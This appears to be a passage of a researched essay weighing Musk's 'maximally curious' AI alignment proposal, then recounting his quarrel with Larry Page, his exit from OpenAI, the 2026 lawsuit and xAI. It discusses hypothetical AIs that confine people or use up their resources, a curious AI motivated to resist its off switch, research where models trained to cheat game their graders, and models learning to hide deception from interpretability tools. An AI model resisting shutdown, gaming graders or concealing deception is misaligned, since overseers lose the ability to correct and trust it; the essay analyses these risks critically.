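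Yudkowsky and Soares's other objection, made in the supplement, is that "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for producing truths. In a hypothetical example, an AI that cares only about knowledge gives 10 points to leaving humanity alone, because people keep doing new things, and 12 to studying people in confinement, because experiments answer questions that watching can't. It gives 50 to turning the resources people live on into telescopes, accelerators and computers, so it chooses that plan. Humans do interest the AI, but it has to compare them with everything else it could do with the same matter and energy.

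Turning the curiosity down changes nothing by itself. If every score halves, the plans earn 5, 6 and 25, and the order stays the same. A second value can change the order. Let the AI also give each plan points for human welfare, multiply them by a weight w, and add the result to the points for knowledge:

score = knowledge + w × welfare

| Invented plan | Knowledge | Welfare | Score, w = 1 | Score, w = 5 | Score, w = 0.1, knowledge capped at 10 |
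|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave humanity alone | 10 | 10 | 20 | 60 | 11 |
| Study people in confinement | 12 | 2 | 14 | 22 | 10.2 |
| Turn their resources into instruments | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 |

The AI would prefer leaving people alone to confining them once w exceeds 0.25, but it would prefer leaving them alone to using their resources for instruments only once w exceeds 4, so an AI with a mild fondness for people would still take their resources. If better technology raised the value of the instruments from 50 to 500, w would have to exceed 49, so goodwill that protected us from a weaker AI might not protect us from a stronger one.

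As the last column shows, moderate curiosity does help if it means that the AI has no use for knowledge beyond a certain amount. All three plans then tie on knowledge, so even a slight regard for welfare is enough to tip the AI's choice in our favor. Without any regard for welfare, the plans stay tied. By this reasoning, "maximum" was the most dangerous word in Musk's description of TruthGPT, because it implies no such limit on the AI's curiosity.

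Musk has a decent reply about the instruments. He told Patel that eliminating humanity would yield only a "very small number" of extra robots or solar cells, and the AI would never see how humanity might evolve. An AI with the rest of the solar system to build from would hardly need the Earth. In the example, if our resources added 5 points instead of 50, a purely curious AI would have no reason to destroy us for them, but it would still choose confinement, by 12 points to 10. The reply also depends on the AI already being established in space. An AI that starts on Earth would find our resources closest.

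He was less convincing about step 2. Humans, he said, are "more interesting than rocks", and Earth is more interesting than Mars. Patel objected that the AI could turn the same atoms into something even more interesting. Musk answered that many copies of one robot would be dull. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, replied in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* that the AI could make the robots different from each other. Another page of Yudkowsky and Soares's supplement, *Won't AI find us fascinating or historically important?*, likewise argues that the most fascinating minds an AI could build and study would almost certainly not be human.

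A defender could answer that humans are irreplaceable evidence, because they are the only known technological species and so perhaps the best clue to what others might be like. A related defence is that an AI might discover a use for humans later, and that re-creating them would take more resources than keeping them in the meantime. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, a mock plea to a future AI not to preserve us, objects that nobody has done the calculation. It grants that some of these arguments are good reasons to keep some humans, but far fewer than are alive now. A detailed record might also serve the AI's purpose as well as living people would.

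### The case for honesty

Musk also has an argument for truth that does not depend on humans being interesting. He told Patel that programming an AI to lie, or giving it contradictory beliefs, could make it "go insane and do terrible things". His example is HAL 9000, the ship's computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. In his telling, HAL was ordered to take the astronauts to the monolith without letting them know about it, so it decided to deliver them dead. Mowshowitz instead reads HAL as a machine that did what its makers asked rather than what they wanted.

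A modest version of Musk's claim has some support. Højmark and colleagues cite experiments in which training a model to cheat on its tasks also made it behave worse on unrelated prompts. They also tested versions of an open model that other researchers had trained to cheat, and found them far more responsive to the grader's preferences than the unmodified model. Their behavior shifted by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. Bad behavior learned in training can therefore spread, and an AI that reports truthfully on its own plans would be much easier to supervise. This is a good reason to train for honesty, but not a reason to think that an honest AI would want people to live. The evidence also concerns cheating on tasks, which is different from the political correctness Musk had in mind.

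Alexander also defends part of the plan. At the xAI launch in July 2023, Musk said he preferred curiosity to programmed morality because "you have to ask whose morality". Alexander shares that worry, since locking today's values into a superintelligence might permanently stop moral progress. He calls understanding the universe an admirable goal for an AI but says it "just can't be the whole alignment strategy."

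Alexander would rather have an AI that follows orders. Musk could order it to be curious, and if it started vivisecting people, he could order it to stop. An AI that is curious by nature would have no reason to obey him. The two disagree mainly about whether such control is possible. Musk does not believe that anyone will be able to give a superintelligence orders, and if he is right, Alexander's safeguard fails. But if no one can control the AI, the choice of its values matters even more, and it still doesn't follow that curiosity is the right one.

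### How Musk has restated the idea

Musk's language changed within three months of the Fox interview. At the xAI launch, he said he wanted a "maximally curious, maximally truth-seeking" AI, which he called "the best thing I can come up with from an AI safety standpoint". He cited the Waluigi effect, named after the evil double of a Nintendo character, as another reason to avoid explicit morality. The theory is that teaching a model to be good also teaches it exactly how to be bad. Alexander replied that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT very hard against Nazism without producing a Nazi ChatGPT, and that if the effect were real, a curious AI could also flip and come to love boring moon rocks.

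By February 2026 Musk had broadened the goal. He told Patel that understanding the universe requires intelligence and probably consciousness, so an AI with that mission would want to spread both. He said it would also want humanity to expand, because it would be curious about where humanity was going. Mowshowitz answered that the easiest way to know where humanity is going is to make sure it goes nowhere. Musk also said that to understand the universe "you have to be curious and you have to exist". An AI that reasoned this way would have a motive to resist the hardware off switch he had recommended to Carlson.

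Two months later, testifying in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he compared AI to a "very smart child" who can't be controlled once grown, but in whom a parent can instill honesty, integrity and being good (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Honesty was part of his original idea, but integrity and goodness are the sort of explicit morality he had warned against in 2023. Deciding whose morality to teach is as hard for a parent as for a programmer. He had been inconsistent on this from the start, though. According to NTD, he said in the Fox interview that he wanted the AI trained to care about humanity, and an AI that cared about humanity would not need to find us interesting to spare us.

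In July 2026 Musk told The Economist that humans would probably no longer be in control in ten years (*Elon Musk on AI*, 2026). He now used the chimpanzee comparison to cast doubt on human control, saying he found it as hard to imagine people in charge of a superintelligence as chimpanzees in charge of people, according to 赵, in *马斯克最新访谈*. Asked whether he still put the risk of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20%, he did not dispute the figure, and said he would board a rocket with those odds of blowing up. Fortune reported that he wanted rival laboratories to review each other's most advanced models before release, with the government stepping in only if a company ignored a problem. This proposal did not rely on AI being curious.

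He returned to the original argument in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August and broadcast on 20 October. According to 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he again called truth and curiosity the most important principles for a safe AI, and said a superintelligence would treat humans roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, watching from a distance without trying to rule them. 凤凰网's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026) reports him saying that a curious AI might even prefer to see humanity develop and settle other planets.

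His newest version makes people part of the AI's goal. On a podcast that Tablet magazine released on 1 December 2026, he suggested that an AI could aim to maximize humanity's overall freedom of action, according to the summary in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). This improves on curiosity as a goal because the AI would no longer be comparing people with telescopes. It doesn't solve the training problem, though, and because one person's freedom often limits another's, someone would still have to decide how to combine them into a total.

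There is no known published xAI method for giving a model such a goal, and no known test of whether a curious model would protect people. When Patel asked about the company's technical approach, Musk described "debuggers" that would trace a mistake or an attempted deception back through the model, if necessary to single neurons, and praised Anthropic's work on this. Such tools could help catch a lying AI, but they wouldn't show whether an AI with the intended goal would be safe. Mowshowitz also worried about how Musk would use them, because a model trained against its own debugger may learn to hide its deceptions instead of stopping them. He reported that xAI's former safety team had left and that Musk had responded that safety is everyone's job there. The company has a safety framework, which Mowshowitz called "no good very bad" in *AI #132 Part 2*.

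xAI could start with the method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3. It could teach one copy of Grok that its grader rewards the truth and another that its grader rewards something else, then count how often each copy tells the truth.

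## Musk's account of his breaks with Larry Page and OpenAI

Musk told Carlson that OpenAI grew out of an argument with Google's Larry Page, who had been a close friend. Musk said he used to stay at Page's house in Palo Alto and talk to him about AI safety late into the night. He said Page wanted digital superintelligence, "basically digital god, as soon as possible". When Musk asked how they would make sure humanity was all right, he said, Page called him a "speciesist", someone biased towards his own species. "That was the last straw," Musk said, according to NTD. Google had by then bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, and Musk estimated that together they had about three quarters of the world's AI talent. He helped start OpenAI as a counterweight.

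Musk said he then took his "eye off the ball", and OpenAI became closed and profit-making, while Microsoft gained "a very strong say" in it, if not direct control. Carlson, rather than Musk, suggested the world needed "a third option", according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Tells Tucker Carlson He'll Launch ChatGPT Rival*. Musk agreed to try to create one, though he admitted he was starting very late.

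### The quarrel with Page

Page almost certainly did use the word "specieist". Max Tegmark heard him and described the argument in *Life 3.0* (2017), six years before Musk told the story on Fox. According to Tegmark, it took place on 18 July 2015, at a party that Musk and his then wife gave in Napa Valley. It began after cocktails and ran into the small hours while a growing circle of guests listened. At times Page accused Musk of being "specieist", meaning that he treated some life forms as inferior just because they were made of silicon. Tegmark was not a neutral witness, since Musk had pledged money that January for a research programme run by Tegmark's institute. But he also liked Page and called his case for digital life eloquent.

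In *Ego, fear and money*, New York Times reporters Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) later placed the quarrel beside a fire pit on the first night of a three-day party for Musk's 44th birthday, where some of the more than 30 guests gathered to hear it. They had interviewed two guests, one of whom may have been Tegmark. Musk had told Carlson that "there were witnesses", without naming any, as Al-Sibai reported in *Elon Musk Claims Google Co-Founder Is Building a “Digital God”*. The guests' presence makes sense of that remark, since his talk of late nights at Page's house suggests a private conversation.

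Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023), in *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, also sets the quarrel in Napa Valley but gives a different year, placing it at Musk's birthday party in 2013. This is hard to reconcile with Musk's statement to Carlson that Google had already bought DeepMind, because the purchase became public only in January 2014. Musk and Page may have had much the same argument twice. They were certainly at odds by the end of 2013, when Musk tried to arrange financing to stop the purchase and told DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

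The phrase "digital god" has less support. In Al-Sibai's fuller quotation, Musk says "basically a digital god, if you will", which sounds like his own way of describing Page's wish for superintelligence. Fortune then inserted "become" into the quotation, so that Page seemed to want to be a god himself. In Tegmark's account, Page worries that fear of AI would delay a digital utopia, which does support the part about haste.

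Page does not seem to have answered publicly. Al-Sibai asked Google for comment and printed no reply, and Metz and colleagues quote none from Page, so his side of the argument comes from other people. In Isaacson's account, Page asked why it would matter if machines surpassed humans, since consciousness in a machine would be just as valuable. One could agree with that and still object, as Musk did, to being killed by the machine. On the danger, Tegmark recounts Page saying that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free, and Musk repeatedly asking why he was so confident. In Metz and colleagues' less comforting version, Page expected many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources and the best to win.

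Musk may have moved closer to Page's view since then. After the podcast with Patel in February 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that Musk seemed less concerned about whether humans survived, as long as the AIs were conscious and intelligent. That is a critic's interpretation, and Musk still says he wants humanity to flourish.

### Did the insult lead to OpenAI?

In April 2026 Musk made a bigger claim about the insult, testifying that "the reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'" at a meeting in 2015 (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*).

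The dates count against this account. On 25 May 2015, almost eight weeks before the party Tegmark describes, Altman emailed Musk to propose a "Manhattan Project for AI". In the email, which came out through Musk's own lawsuit, Altman wrote that if someone was going to build the technology, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation, and in June he agreed to a more detailed plan. So they were discussing the idea before the party, and at least part of it came from Altman, although Musk told Carlson that he "came up with the name and the concept". If Isaacson's date is right, the insult came before Altman's email, but more than two years before OpenAI opened in December 2015. Musk's description of the insult on Fox as "the last straw" fits the evidence better than his testimony does.

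Musk had other reasons to want a rival to Google. DeepMind's founders had made an independent ethics board a condition of the company's sale to Google. According to Metz and colleagues, the board first met at SpaceX on 14 August 2015, with Musk taking part. Isaacson says it never met again and that Musk thought it worthless.

Musk gave no source for his three-quarters figure, and there is no agreed way to count AI talent. Google was certainly buying a lot of it. Metz and colleagues describe an auction in which Google paid $44 million to hire Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, and two of his students. Baidu, the Chinese internet company, was still bidding when Hinton stopped the sale, and Facebook offered DeepMind's founders more money than Google did. Musk was right that Google was ahead, but he overstated its lead by calling the situation "unipolar", because other rich companies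 were bidding for the same people.

The insult probably didn't end Musk's friendship with Page by itself, and by Musk's own account, founding OpenAI did more to end it. Metz and colleagues say the two men stopped speaking soon after the party. But Musk told Isaacson that Page "refused to hang out with me anymore" after Musk recruited Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's best researchers, to OpenAI. Fortune puts the salary that lured Sutskever at $1.9 million. Musk also said on Fox that Page "got very upset with me about OpenAI", as quoted by Business Insider.

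### How Musk left OpenAI

Musk left OpenAI after losing a fight over who would run it, though his phrase "took my eye off the ball" suggests that the organization changed while he was busy elsewhere.

Neither side mentioned the main dispute at the time. In February 2018 OpenAI said Musk's departure would remove "a potential future conflict", because Tesla was doing more AI work of its own. A year later Musk tweeted that Tesla had been competing for some of the same people as OpenAI and that he disagreed with some of what the OpenAI team wanted to do. Fortune (2023) quotes both explanations, which may well be true.

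By 2017 OpenAI's founders had decided that a nonprofit could not raise enough money to compete, and they discussed adding a for-profit company. Musk wanted to be its chief executive. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* that he also sought a majority stake and four of the seven board seats. Metz and colleagues, citing four people familiar with the matter, say that late that year he planned to take control of OpenAI and combine it with Tesla. He left after the other founders refused.

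OpenAI published some of the emails in March and December 2024, after Musk sued it. In September 2017, Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control" of the new company, but that this would change quickly. Sutskever and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied that they did not want a structure in which he could become a dictator if he chose. Musk answered that he had had enough, and that they could either start something of their own or continue OpenAI as a nonprofit. He said he would stop funding it until they committed themselves. In early 2018, he forwarded a proposal that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla, which would serve as OpenAI's "cash cow", and called the proposal exactly right.

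When the first batch of emails came out, Musk wrote on X that he would drop the lawsuit if OpenAI changed its name to ClosedAI. At trial, he said his majority would have shrunk as new shareholders came in, just as his stake in Tesla had fallen from a majority to about 15%. His 2017 email supports this, since he wrote in it that his control would be temporary. OpenAI's lawyers replied that he had given no assurance that he would ever give up his board majority.

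A month after the Fox interview, David Faber asked Musk whether he should have got some control in return for his money (CNBC, 2023). "I fully admit to being a huge idiot here," Musk said. He did not mention that he had asked for control and his co-founders had refused.

In the same interview, Musk compared OpenAI to a charity for saving the Amazon rainforest that becomes a lumber company and sells the trees. The analogy captures a donor's sense of betrayal well, but in 2017 Musk had offered to run a for-profit OpenAI himself.

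His complaint about secrecy has a similar weakness. In a tweet quoted by Fortune (2023), he said he had named OpenAI for open source, software that anyone may inspect and reuse, and that a closed company was "not what I intended at all". But OpenAI's founding certificate committed it to open-sourcing its technology only "when applicable". In January 2016 Sutskever wrote to him that it would make sense to "start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building advanced AI, and that it was fine not to share the science. Musk answered "Yup". He could still fairly say that he had agreed to secrecy for safety reasons rather than commercial ones.

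Musk's claims about Microsoft, which invested $13 billion in OpenAI between 2019 and 2023, had a stronger basis. He told Faber that Microsoft had rights to OpenAI's software and models and could cut OpenAI off at any time. Events in November 2023 partly supported his view. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and took him back within days, under pressure from large investors and from employees who threatened to leave with him. Because the employees' threat also mattered, the reversal is better evidence of Microsoft's influence than of its control.

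### How much Musk gave

Musk's figure for his donations has fallen over time. In March 2023 he tweeted that he had given about $100 million. Two months later he told Faber he wasn't sure, but it was "on the order of $50 million". At the trial, the figure was about $38 million, paid between December 2015 and May 2017.

The last figure is the best supported, and it is consistent with OpenAI's 2024 statement that Musk gave less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million. That would make his share less than a third of the nonprofit's donations, though he may have supplied most of the money early on, as the AP's description of OpenAI as "primarily funded by Musk" suggests. In November 2015 he had urged the founders to announce $1 billion in commitments and promised to cover whatever the others did not provide.

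Besides giving money, Musk put a lot of effort into recruiting Sutskever, who by Musk's account changed his mind several times. Musk told Faber that OpenAI "wouldn't exist without me". That may be true even if his story about Page does not explain why OpenAI was founded.

### The trial

Musk sued in 2024, and the trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust by using money given for a public purpose to build a business that made insiders rich. His lawyer Steven Molo argued that after setting up the for-profit company in 2019, they moved the nonprofit's staff and intellectual property into it and treated the nonprofit as a "shell". Molo also said that OpenAI abandoned its commitments to safety and open source after a $10 billion deal with Microsoft in 2023. Musk wanted the court to remove both men and dismantle the for-profit company.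 He also asked for up to $150 billion, which would have gone to OpenAI's nonprofit foundation rather than to him.

OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever and that Musk had supported a for-profit arm. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy argued that his donations came without conditions, so there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. Savitt, who led the defence, told jurors that Musk was suffering from "sour grapes" after losing a power struggle and now wanted to hurt a competitor.

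Some evidence suggests that resentment was not Musk's only motive. Isaacson describes both resentment and sincere worry, and reports that Musk declined shares in the for-profit company when Altman offered them in February 2023. Altman told the journalist Kara Swisher that Musk was "a jerk" but did really care about the future of humanity.

The jury did not decide any of this because it found that Musk had sued too late. Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2026) reports that the nine jurors reached that finding unanimously on 18 May, after less than two hours. The jury was advisory, so the decision was up to Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. She agreed, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, and dismissed the case, including a claim against Microsoft.

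The jury had to decide when Musk had known enough to sue. He testified that his early enthusiasm had given way to a loss of confidence, and that he had concluded only in late 2022 that the others were betraying their promise. The jury found that he had noticed the conduct he complained of more than three years before he sued. His public statements support that finding. In September 2020 he tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft", which was also the core of what he later told Carlson, and which suggests he was still following the company fairly closely.

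The verdict was about a deadline, so it did not decide whether OpenAI broke its founding promises. Savitt said afterwards that it confirmed the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", but it can't confirm that either. Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said he would appeal. There is no known ruling on an appeal.

### The third option

According to Isaacson, Musk gave the first researchers at xAI three goals in April 2023, the month of the Fox interview: a program that could write computer code, a politically neutral chatbot, and eventually a general AI that would pursue truth and might, for example, design a better rocket engine. He did not ask for a nonprofit, and xAI gave up its status as a public benefit corporation in 2024, although Musk had told Faber that the profit motive made Google potentially dangerous.

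In March 2024, less than three weeks after Musk first sued OpenAI, xAI released the weights of Grok-1, the numbers the model had learned in training. Anyone could download the model and use it for almost any purpose, though xAI did not publish the training data. In August 2025 it released the weights of Grok 2.5, under a licence that forbids using them to train other companies' models. OpenAI released two open-weight models with fewer restrictions that month. At the trial, Musk testified that xAI's advanced models were not yet open. By April 2026, both companies had released some open models but kept their best ones closed.

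Musk restricts his data as well. In January 2023 he began working out how to charge other companies for Twitter's posts, and that July he temporarily limited how many posts users could read, to stop Google and Microsoft from collecting them for training. xAI also sued OpenAI, accusing it of inducing a former engineer to steal xAI's trade secrets. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 because xAI had failed to show that OpenAI did so, according to Reuters' *US judge dismisses Musk's xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Protecting trade secrets is normal for a business, but Musk had said an AI laboratory should be something other than a business.

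xAI is no more independent of a large corporation than OpenAI was. It merged with X, formerly Twitter, in 2025 and became part of SpaceX in February 2026. Musk controls SpaceX, so he has the kind of power over xAI that his co-founders refused him at OpenAI.

The thinking behind OpenAI provides a better defence of xAI. Isaacson says that Musk and Altman decided many independent AI systems would be safer than a few controlled by big corporations, because the independent systems could check one another. By that reasoning, even a closed, profit-making competitor makes AI safer if it is really independent. However, Musk, who had accused OpenAI of training its AI to lie, testified that xAI had "partly" used OpenAI's models to train its own.

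Musk told Carlson that the "two heavyweights" were OpenAI with Microsoft and Google with DeepMind, and he offered a third option. He left out Anthropic, which was already a third option. About 15 people had founded it in 2021 after leaving OpenAI, partly because they thought the Microsoft deal was making OpenAI too commercial. Anthropic is also a for-profit company and has taken billions from Amazon and Google. In October 2026, Musk said that xAI's Grok Bot would use Anthropic's Claude, among other models.
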